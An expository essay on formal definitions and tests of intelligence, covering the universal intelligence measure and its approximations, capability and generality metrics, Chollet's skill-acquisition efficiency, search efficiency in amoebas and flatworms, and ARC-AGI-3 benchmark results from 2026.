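Hassabis's appeal to idealised computers is weak evidence. Any laptop could run any program with enough time and memory, but it can't find the right program on its own. A machine that tried every possible program would eventually find the right one, but few people would call it intelligent. His remark about chess and aircraft is better evidence, because human ancestors evolved without either. People can evidently learn and invent things well outside the conditions that shaped them, even if machines later do some of those things better. Carlsen's losses to computers show that there is a limit to how well people play chess, but people can still adapt to the game.

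Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give different problems. If all possible functions count equally, the abilities of any agent, human or not, cover almost none of them. If the weight goes to problems that arise in a world with stable regularities, people cover a good deal more, and one agent can be more general than another. The two sides could still disagree about how much a system loses by covering many kinds of task instead of one. That depends on how much the tasks have in common, which experiments can measure.

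## Turning the definition into a test

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, but it is a kind of average over environments, so researchers can estimate it by testing the agent on a random sample of them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) uses this method and calls the resulting score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

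### Sampling random programs

Legg and Veness draw programs at random, and each program then serves as an environment. A computer generates random bits until they form a complete program. Any particular short program comes up more often than any particular long one, so simple environments get their extra weight automatically, and the score is a plain average:

```
AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ V(π, p)      summed over N sampled programs p
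```

Here V is the reward that the agent π collects in one trial. Not having to find the shortest program for each environment saves an enormous amount of computing. For the C-test, an earlier test made of letter series, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running over two trillion programs. The drawback is that Legg and Veness know the length of only one program for each environment, and it may not be the shortest.

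The reference machine is a programming language called BF, which has eight one-symbol instructions. At each step, the program takes the agent's action as input and runs. The first number it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the second becomes the observation. The two-symbol program `,.` reads the action and writes it out as the reward, so the agent only has to discover which action has the highest number.

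Some random programs never finish, and no method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness therefore discard any program that needs more than 1,000 computing steps to respond, which removes about 10% of them. They also add an instruction that writes a random symbol, so environments can involve chance. A random bit decides whether to reverse the sign of every reward. In the reversed version of `,.`, the lowest number is best, and an agent that acts at random averages zero over the two versions.

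The test drops Legg and Hutter's rule that an environment's total reward can never exceed 1. Instead, each trial has a fixed length and every step counts equally. A slow learner can still benefit from what it has learned, but its score depends on how long the trials last.

A sample of programs may happen to suit one agent, and running enough programs to even out this luck takes time. Legg and Veness sort programs into groups by features such as length, sample most heavily from the groups with the most uncertain results, and weight each group by its true share of programs. This sampling method made the test about four times as efficient. They also run every program both with and without the reversed rewards, so that good luck in one version tends to cancel bad luck in the other. When comparing two agents, they can give both the same programs.

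### How the agents ranked

The simplest agent acted at random. The next, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action but ignored its observations. Three others were versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimates of the immediate and later reward from each action in each situation. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

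In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as expected, from lowest score to highest: the random agent, Freq, the three versions of Q-learning from simplest to most refined, and MC-AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, while the others kept their order. Its model apparently takes longer to learn but is more powerful in the end. The ranking depends partly on the length of the trial. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per decision consistently raised its score.

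Legg and Veness then altered the reference machine by changing the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, enlarging the observations, swapping the order of reward and observation, and raising the computing limit. Larger sets of symbols slowed learning, but the results were otherwise much the same. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the details of BF, but it is little evidence about other languages. Legg and Veness expected a language built around lists to favour agents that handle lists well. They describe their work as a single data point, though they find it somewhat encouraging that BF was the first and only machine they tried.

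The sample was less trivial than critics of the formula might expect. Almost 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a considerable share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness could not understand many of the environments once the programs reached 30 symbols.

### An adaptive test for any subject

A test with 100,000 steps in each of thousands of environments is too long to give to a chimpanzee. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test meant to work for animals, people and machines of any ability and speed. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any time and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

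They considered plain random sampling wasteful because, by their estimate, the sixteen or so simplest environments have about 95% of the weight, and many environments give the same reward whatever the agent does. A long program does not guarantee a hard environment. If the difficult part lies behind one particular series of ten left-or-right choices, an agent choosing at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

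They therefore restrict the environments in two ways. In a *balanced* environment, rewards run from −1 to 1 and random behaviour earns zero on average. In one of their examples, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of three cells, and the subject presses one of three buttons to choose a cell. It earns 1 for choosing the white ball's cell, −1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty one. In the arrangements they chose, the white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball is never there. Always pressing the first button earns 0.5 on average, always pressing one of the others earns −0.25, and following the white ball earns 1. An ape could receive two bananas for a reward of 1, one for 0 and none for −1.

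The environment must also be *reward-sensitive*, meaning that at every point the subject's actions can affect its reward within a set number of steps. This rules out the permanent "hell" that Leike and Hutter used against AIXI. Unless the scoring gives credit for losing later, it also rules out ordinary draughts, because in some positions every move loses. The rule makes sense for a tester with limited time, but it means the test gives no credit for avoiding fatal mistakes, which matters a great deal in unfamiliar conditions.

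To make complexity computable, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add the logarithm of the program's longest response time to its length. The test then runs as follows:

1. Set the complexity level to 1 and the time per environment to one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment at about that level that the subject has not met. If none is left, raise the level by 1 and look again.
3. Let the subject act until the time runs out, and record its average reward, *r*.
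4. Multiply the level by 1 + *r*/2 and the time by 1.5, then return to step 2.
5. When the tester stops the test, average all the recorded rewards.

A subject that averages 0.5 at level 8 moves up to level 10. If it then averages −0.5, it drops to level 7.5. The first environment lasts a microsecond, too short for a person to do anything, so a person scores zero at first. After 34 rounds, which take about two seconds in total, each environment lasts about a second. Twelve rounds later, environments last about two minutes. A fast program can start scoring much sooner than a person.

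A subject could cheat on a timed test by acting at random until it happened to be ahead and then stopping. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe address this by counting fewer of the subject's steps the longer it stays idle. If it stops after a tenth of the time, only the first tenth of its steps count.

The final score is hard to interpret because it is the average reward, not the level reached. A subject that settles where its gains and losses roughly cancel out will average close to zero, whether it settles at level 5 or level 50. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect intelligent subjects to stay above zero, because complex environments usually contain simple patterns that they can exploit. The level seems a more natural measure of ability, but they treat it only as extra information.

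### People against a simple learning program

A year later, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified, non-adaptive version of the test to 20 people from a university department and ran Q-learning on the same 20 sets of exercises (*Comparing humans and AI agents*, 2011). Each set had seven exercises of 20 to 80 steps, for a total of 350 steps. Each exercise had between three and nine cells linked by possible moves. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in repeating patterns, leaving positive and negative rewards behind them. Subjects could see all the cells and figures but had to work out which figure was which. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so that no image, such as a skull, would identify Evil.

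Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 and the people 0.237, with standard deviations of 0.122 and 0.150. The difference was not statistically significant, either overall or at any number of cells. Rewards tended to be lower for more complex patterns, with a correlation of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people. Complexity therefore accounted for about 20% of the variation in Q-learning's rewards and 7% in people's.

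The comparison had some flaws. With 20 subjects, it could have missed a modest difference. The researchers had also tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings, each in 1,000 practice sessions, whereas the people had no comparable preparation. But the people could carry lessons from one exercise to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time.

Even so, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. Their reasoning relies on a prior judgement about who is more intelligent, but any measure has to fit some such judgements, as Carnap's criterion of similarity requires. Someone committed to universal intelligence could instead accept the result, which fits Legg and Hutter's suspicion about how the human brain would score.

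In the exercises, Good and Evil never reacted to the subject, and people could use little of what they had learned elsewhere. Legg and Veness suspected that the simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the preference for simple programs, which makes rich interaction very unlikely, and wanted more environments that reward social skills and building on earlier knowledge. The test may well have measured how quickly a subject learns a small, arbitrary world from scratch. If so, it failed as a general measure of intelligence because it missed the many other things people are good at.

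### Capability and generality

Agents with the same average score can also have different patterns of success. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) replaced the single score with two. *Capability* reflects how difficult a task an agent can do, and *generality* reflects how consistently it succeeds on tasks up to that difficulty.

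Suppose a test has eight tasks at each of four levels of difficulty. Agent A solves all the tasks at the two easiest levels, half of those at the third and none at the fourth. Agent B solves the five number tasks at every level but none of the three picture tasks.

| Difficulty | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 1 to 2 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 2 to 3 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
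| 3 to 4 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Average score | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Capability | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Generality | 2 | 0.52 |

Both solve 20 of the 32 tasks. To separate them, plot the share of tasks solved, ψ(h), against difficulty *h*:

```
capability   Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh
spread       S = √(2M − Ψ²),   where M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh
generality   Γ = 1/S
```

Capability is the area under the curve, which is 2.5 for both A and B. M is larger when more of the successes come on hard tasks. The spread is √(2M − capability²). For A, M is 3.25, so the spread is √(6.5 − 6.25) = 0.5. For B, M is 5, so the spread is √(10 − 6.25), or about 1.94. An agent that solved everything up to difficulty 2.5 and nothing beyond would have a spread of zero and infinite generality.

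The formula detects B's specialisation from B's failures on easy tasks, given that B can do much harder ones. It does this without using the labels "number" and "picture", which is useful because testers often do not know in advance how to divide tasks into kinds. Generality also makes an agent predictable, since a fully general agent that can solve one task can solve every easier one.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to letter series attempted by 48 people and 12 programs. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they failed simple series that followed other rules. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.36 among the people who attempted the letter series, but were almost unrelated among 496 people who solved mazes, with a correlation of 0.03. Neither result suggests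 a trade-off between capability and generality, though each test used only one kind of puzzle.

A reanalysis of the 2011 comparison found that people and Q-learning had similar capability, but that Q-learning was more general. That would be an odd claim about minds, but here it means only that the program's success fell more regularly as the exercises got harder. The result also depends on how the tester measures difficulty. In a comparison of 419 programs that classify iris flowers, a neural network was the most capable under one measure of difficulty, and a much simpler statistical method was the most capable under another. Reporting capability and generality separately avoids having to weight every environment, but choosing a measure of difficulty raises some of the same problems as choosing a reference machine.

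### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

A task can be difficult in several ways at once. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore rate each task on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025; final version in *Nature*, April 2026). Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover the amount of work involved and how unusual the task is.

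A story about someone who is wrong about where a marble is might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The scale for unusualness helps with the problem of memorised answers, because a language model is more likely to have seen a common question in training.

The 2025 study covered 16,108 text questions from 20 existing benchmarks. The language model GPT-4o rated them all, and on a sample its ratings correlated at an average of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. The calculation uses only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the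 hardest ones would have lowered that percentage to below 40% but left the ability score at 4.3.

Comparing a model's ability profile with a task's demands shows whether the model is likely to succeed and why. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program on each model's record, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's wording, and with a program that used a standard numerical summary of the words.

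The figures below give the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. They are not percentages of correct predictions. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
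| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings predicted no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but did better on unfamiliar ones. Their predicted success rates were also close to the actual rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on unseen benchmarks. This is good evidence that the scales capture something different tasks have in common. However, the figure for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute such falls to a shortage of very hard questions.

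That shortage matters more now, because o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a similar approach to a larger set of 19,535 questions, but none reaches level 5 on any scale and few reach level 4. Every question requires some language ability, but 97% require only level 1 or 2, which could make a strong model's language ability hard to estimate.

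The numbered levels also need a common meaning, since a 4 in logic may not be as hard as a 4 in chemistry. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes estimating what share of the world's population could answer each question. The estimates start from people's results on existing tests, and a language model is used to adjust for differences in factors such as education, age and health. The levels are logarithmic, so each step up means success is rarer by the same factor. This makes the scales easier to compare but ties them to human ability, which Legg and Hutter's definition was meant to avoid. The method also gives little guidance on tasks that no human can do.

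All these ratings apply to written questions, most of which need only an answer. The original definition was about an agent that acts, sees what happens and adjusts. A model could have an excellent profile on these scales and still be slow to learn the rules of an unfamiliar world.

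## Intelligence as efficiency in learning and search

Most of the tests described so far score an agent that worked out a solution the same as one that already had it. A rival view is that intelligence lies in how little learning and search an agent needs to cope with something new, rather than in how much it can already do.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang chose this definition using four criteria much like Carnap's, but replaced exactness with the requirement that a definition draw a sharp boundary. This definition separates systems that change with experience from systems that do not.

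In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a system works with insufficient knowledge and resources if it is finite, is open to new information and works in real time. A program that stores the best reply to every position in noughts and crosses has all the knowledge it needs, so it does not have to adapt. A doctor in an emergency department, by contrast, meets unfamiliar symptoms and has to act before all the test results arrive.

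Wang measures intelligence by the rate at which capability rises. This resembles the original IQ, which divided a child's mental age by their actual age. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 120 had learned as much as a typical twelve-year-old. This worked because children start with similar innate abilities, so what they can do at ten indicates fairly well how fast they learn. Computers start with very different abilities, and a program's performance on one day does not show whether it learned a skill or came with it.

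Learning from experience helps only when the future resembles the past. Wang cites David Hume, who argued in 1748 that nothing guarantees this resemblance, even as a matter of probability. In the coin game, counting heads is useful if the coins' bias changes every thousand rounds, but not if it changes at random every round, because then no strategy does better than another. Adapting to unpredictable change therefore helps only if the change is slow or regular enough for experience to remain useful.

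An intelligent agent can also fail through no fault of its own. Wang therefore judges a system by whether it would reach its goal if the future were consistent with its experience, rather than by whether it actually does. This is fair to an agent whose environment suddenly changes, but it is hard to apply because a tester has to decide which past regularities should have continued, and the same history usually supports several answers.

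### Skill that preparation can buy

Chollet's main complaint in *On the Measure of Intelligence* is that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and then copy the action from whichever stored situation best matches a new one. With enough examples it would play any video game well, but it would have learned almost nothing it could use elsewhere. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were similar. OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play, but it used only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

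Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for other tasks, whereas a chess program may have no such abilities.

Chollet describes several levels of generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. A program that has already worked through every position in noughts and crosses does not generalise, because nothing about the game is uncertain. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen, as in Wozniak's coffee test. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the agent has met.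 In 2019 Chollet found examples of it only in humans and possibly some other animals.

New levels of a video game usually test only local generalisation, since developers who have the level generator can produce as much practice material as they like. To test broad generalisation, Chollet suggests training an agent on one game and measuring how much experience it needs to learn related games that the agent's developers have not seen.

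This requirement that the developers should not have seen the games reflects what Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation, the kind that matters most to him. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of a kind found in human intelligence tests. Its author, T. G. Evans, had worked out how to solve such puzzles and put the method into the program, so he knew the type of puzzle even when a particular puzzle was new to the program. A test of developer-aware generalisation must therefore keep its tasks secret from both the developers and the program.

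### Chollet's formula

The formal definition separates a learning system from what it produces. The system practises a task and then outputs a "skill program", which responds to new situations without the system's help. For example, the system might be a training algorithm and the skill program a trained game-player. Chollet attributes intelligence to the system and skill to the program.

Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required level of skill on new situations, and R the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice situations. A₀ is the learning system before practice and A_t is the system at step *t*. K(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when x is available for free. The definition uses three quantities:

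```
generalisation difficulty   G = K(S | R, A₀) / K(S)
prior knowledge             P = [K(S) − K(S | A₀)] / K(S)
experience                  E = Σ [K(S | A_t) − K(S | A_t, data_t)] / K(S)
```

P is the share of the solution that the system contains at the start. G is the share still missing after combining the initial system with the shortest program that fits the practice situations. E is the total useful information that was new to the system at each step of practice. Information the system fails to absorb counts again the next time it comes up, so slow learners accumulate more experience.

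```
intelligence = average over tasks of  ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E)
```

Here θ is the required skill and ω is the value the tester places on the task. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that lead to a solution, so an agent that learns the task half the time gets roughly half the credit.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and three agents all reach the required skill. For simplicity, ω and θ are both 1 and every curriculum succeeds.

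| Agent | Solution built in | P | E | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 100 bits | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prepared agent | 800 bits | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Drilled agent | 100 bits | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The quick learner scores five times as high as the prepared agent, although P + E is 1.2 for both. Apart from lucky guesses, an agent must get its information about the solution from its design or from practice, so any agent that ends up with all of S must have a P + E of at least 1. The two scores differ because G differs. The prepared agent's design already contains most of what the practice situations leave out, so the test involves little that its developer had not provided for.

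The drilled agent started with as little as the quick learner but had to repeat the same practice situations many times. More varied practice would not necessarily improve its score. As practice comes to cover everything in the test, R becomes sufficient for the test as well, and G falls towards zero. Skill acquired from unlimited data therefore adds almost nothing to the score.

Chollet also departs from Legg and Hutter on Occam's razor. Under his definition, a system that always produces the simplest program that fits its data can succeed only at tasks where G is zero. In one of his examples, a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but fails on the next number, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. But if −0.1 had been "false", the short rule would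 have been right and the longer program wrong, so the example does not show that longer programs generalise better. It is still a good reason to keep old data, which may support a different rule later.

### Measuring prior knowledge

None of these quantities is computable, and Chollet accepts that fully measuring prior knowledge is usually impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, on the same tasks and at a level of skill that all of them can reach. The most intelligent system is the one that needs the least experience to reach that level. This is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it cannot be used to compare a crow with a computer program if their prior knowledge is too different.

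For comparisons with humans, Chollet borrows a list of innate assumptions from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. People expect objects to hold together and persist, expect agents to pursue goals, and have a basic sense of small numbers and geometry. He argues that such a list should be fairly short, because evolution can store information in genes only slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a long time. Other species share many of these assumptions. Psychologists have not settled exactly what humans are born with.

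Deciding what counts as knowledge is a deeper problem. Chollet says that innate assumptions about how to learn, such as that causes and effects follow regular patterns, should not count against an agent because they are part of its intelligence. But P includes anything in the initial system that helps to specify the solution, whether it is a fact or a method of learning. Chollet admits that the line between the two is subjective, so where an evaluator draws it partly determines which agent is rated more intelligent. For example, the brain's navigation machinery could count as knowledge about space or as a specialised way of learning routes.

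For a trained model, the measurement also depends on whether it starts before or after training. Suppose a language model is trained on a large part of the internet and then given a new kind of puzzle. If A₀ is the untrained network, all that training counts as experience, and E may be very large because training repeats a lot of information. If A₀ is the finished model, the training counts as prior knowledge, and G may be small because the model already contains much of the solution. Nobody can say exactly how much of the solution was in the training text.

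Counting training examples is a crude substitute, but it can be informative. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026) reports that the winners of a 2025 contest using puzzles in a format Chollet designed needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. This suggests much of their skill came from preparation.

### Experts who have stopped learning

If intelligence is the rate at which capability rises, a surgeon at the height of her career who is no longer improving apparently has zero intelligence. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggest giving task success a slightly larger role in Wang's definition, partly because that would bring it closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts.

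Wang can reply that intelligence depends on what a system can learn, and that the surgeon has run out of things to learn in her usual work. If she had to use an unfamiliar instrument, her performance would start low and rise again. A harder case for this view is a person who can no longer form lasting memories but can still work out an unfamiliar puzzle in an afternoon. That person's abilities are no greater the next day, yet it would be strange to call them unintelligent.

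Chollet's separation of system and skill program makes this case hard to classify. He allows a skill program to have working memory and to adapt to new situations within its task, although he does not regard it as intelligent. The patient is using an existing skill if "solving puzzles" is one task, but learning a new skill every time if each puzzle is a separate task. Chollet says that his test phase is only a conceptual device, and that a real test belongs in the practice phase because the whole person keeps adapting. The patient then still counts as intelligent, but the boundary between learning and skill depends on how the tester divides up tasks.

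In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of it. This seems right. A surgeon's judgement is valuable whether or not she is still improving, but how quickly she masters a new instrument is better evidence of how she will cope when her work changes.

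The choice of tasks brings back the weighting problem, because the tester uses ω to set how much each task counts. Chollet accepts this and calls the choice subjective. He would use tasks that matter to people, and that choice could easily change the results. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

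Chollet defines an agent's scope as the valuable tasks it can learn. An agent that could learn only one task, but learned it very efficiently, would have an excellent average efficiency over its scope. This is one reason he insists on comparing agents over a shared set of tasks.

The formula measures efficiency only in terms of information. Chollet notes that one could also measure it in computation, time, energy or risk. Risk matters especially to animals, because exploring something new may teach them a lot but may also kill them.

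### Comparing an organism with blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, measure how much cost an organism saves compared with searching at random. They start from the psychologist William James's idea that intelligence means reaching a fixed goal by variable means. They describe a problem by its possible states, the moves between them and the cost of each move, the moves that are impossible, the way the organism evaluates states, and how far ahead it can look. The measure is:

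```
search efficiency = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)
```

Here τ_blind is the expected cost of reaching the goal by random moves, and τ_agent is the organism's expected cost. A score of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each additional point is a tenfold increase in efficiency. If a search has several independent stages, their scores add up.

Their simpler example is an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, that follows a chemical signal to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. They estimate that the amoeba would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to get there by wandering at random. Following the signal takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times as efficient and scores about 2.2 to 2.3. Another common formula for random movement halves the estimated wandering time and gives a score of 1.9 to 2.0. The choice of formula makes little difference here because the blind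 search is a physical process that researchers can observe and the alternative formulas are fairly similar.

### Flatworms in barium

The other example is a flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow its head. Barium, which blocks the channels that let potassium through cell membranes, was presumably scarce in the water where the worms' ancestors lived. In an experiment that Emmons-Bell and colleagues reported in 2019, about 83% of worms in a barium solution lost their heads within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had complete heads that tolerated barium. After 30 days in fresh water, the worms had lost this tolerance, and a second exposure destroyed their heads within 24 hours.

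About 2,700 of the worm's genes, roughly 2% of the total, differed in activity between the new heads and ordinary ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to change the activity of a particular ten of these genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways of choosing ten genes from 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm took 37 days, which gives it a score of about 21.

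Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that ten genes have to change together. The table below repeats their calculation with smaller numbers.

| Genes that must change together | Time for blind search | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |

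If only two genes matter, the worm is hardly better than chance. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked, the score would fall by 6 points. The experiment did not establish how many genes have to change or how many combinations would work.

A simple search could achieve even a score of 21. Suppose each of the ten changes helped a little by itself, and the worm kept whatever helped. In each round, 100,000 cells could test all 2,700 genes individually. Ten rounds of 30 hours each would be enough, and would take less than two weeks. This process would be faster than the real worm, without using any information about barium. Blind search over whole combinations is therefore a very weak standard.

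Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that their measure is only as good as its baseline. They note that for a small network of brain cells, an observer could define random search over connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of signals, and that each choice would change the score. They see it as a virtue that the measure forces researchers to state these choices. That is an advantage over vague claims that worms are clever, but it does not make the amoeba's score comparable with the worm's, because the amoeba's baseline is a measured physical movement and the worm's is a guess about combinations of genes.

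A later experiment makes the worms' score look less certain. *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026) examined worms individually, whereas the earlier study pooled them and did not control for the effects of regrowing a head. Only 132 genes differed in expression between barium-adapted worms and intact ones, and 42 of those also differed in worms that had regrown from tail pieces in ordinary water. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the later one used whole worms, which may hide changes confined to the head. But replacing 2,700 with 132, while still assuming that ten genes must change together, lowers the score from 21 to about 8.

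The barium-adapted worms also reached similar results. Ten of the twelve shared one pattern of gene activity, and the other two may have had a second. Worms living alone showed almost the same pattern as worms living in groups. Kapsetaki and colleagues say that the successful response may be "intrinsically encoded". Some of the genes that were more active in the ten worms than in the other two are involved in responses to heavy metals such as copper and cadmium. The worms may therefore have been using a defence that evolved against other threats, even if barium was new to their ancestors.

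Search efficiency does not subtract prior knowledge, so a worm with a ready-made response to barium would recover faster and score higher than one that had to find a response by trial. Chollet's formula would give it less credit, because natural selection would already have supplied most of the solution. Researchers could test for learning by repeatedly exposing the same worms to barium and timing how long they take to grow tolerant heads. If recovery became faster with each exposure, the worms would be retaining something from experience, even though they lose their tolerance in fresh water.

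## Testing AI agents in environments they were not prepared for

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test that applies Chollet's definition of intelligence using small video games that come without instructions. Chollet co-founded the foundation and designed the test. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading AI models all scored below 1%. By December one of them had scored 100%, but only with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

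### Games without instructions

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shapes matter or how to win. In the game cd82, one key turns a container, another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. Players can learn this only by pressing keys and watching what changes.

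Each game has several levels. The first is so easy that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The game waits for every move, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers relied only on the innate assumptions in Core Knowledge, such as the assumption that objects persist. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared the games with each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as their separate solutions combined. This applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, because things with a common structure have a short joint description.

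In the earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker knows the task and has all the information from the start, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to act to get information and also has to work out the goal.

The foundation has published 25 of the 135 games, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the other 55 for its annual competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on the first attempt. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

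### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on a level with a human baseline, which is roughly the median for the people who finished that level:

```
level score = (human actions / agent actions)²      up to a maximum of 115%
```

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the agent earns 1% for the level. If it takes 20, it earns 25%. In official tests, the foundation saves money by stopping a run at five times the human number of actions, so an agent that needs 100 actions would not earn the 1%.

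Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck earns 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns only 25%. This fits the view of intelligence as efficiency, but it means the score is not the share of games an agent can solve.

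A score of 100% is also above the human average. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the official records of people's games to estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. The average is below 100% because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, and most testers failed some levels or were slow on others.

The test counts only moves that affect the game. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, it does not count how much thinking the agent does. It also does not count what the agent learned before the test, which would lower the agent's score under Chollet's own formula.

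### The results of 2026

The official scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum in about eight months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
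| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. At launch, the foundation gave the models almost no harness. It told each model in the prompt that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win, and it carried the text of each reply over to the next turn.

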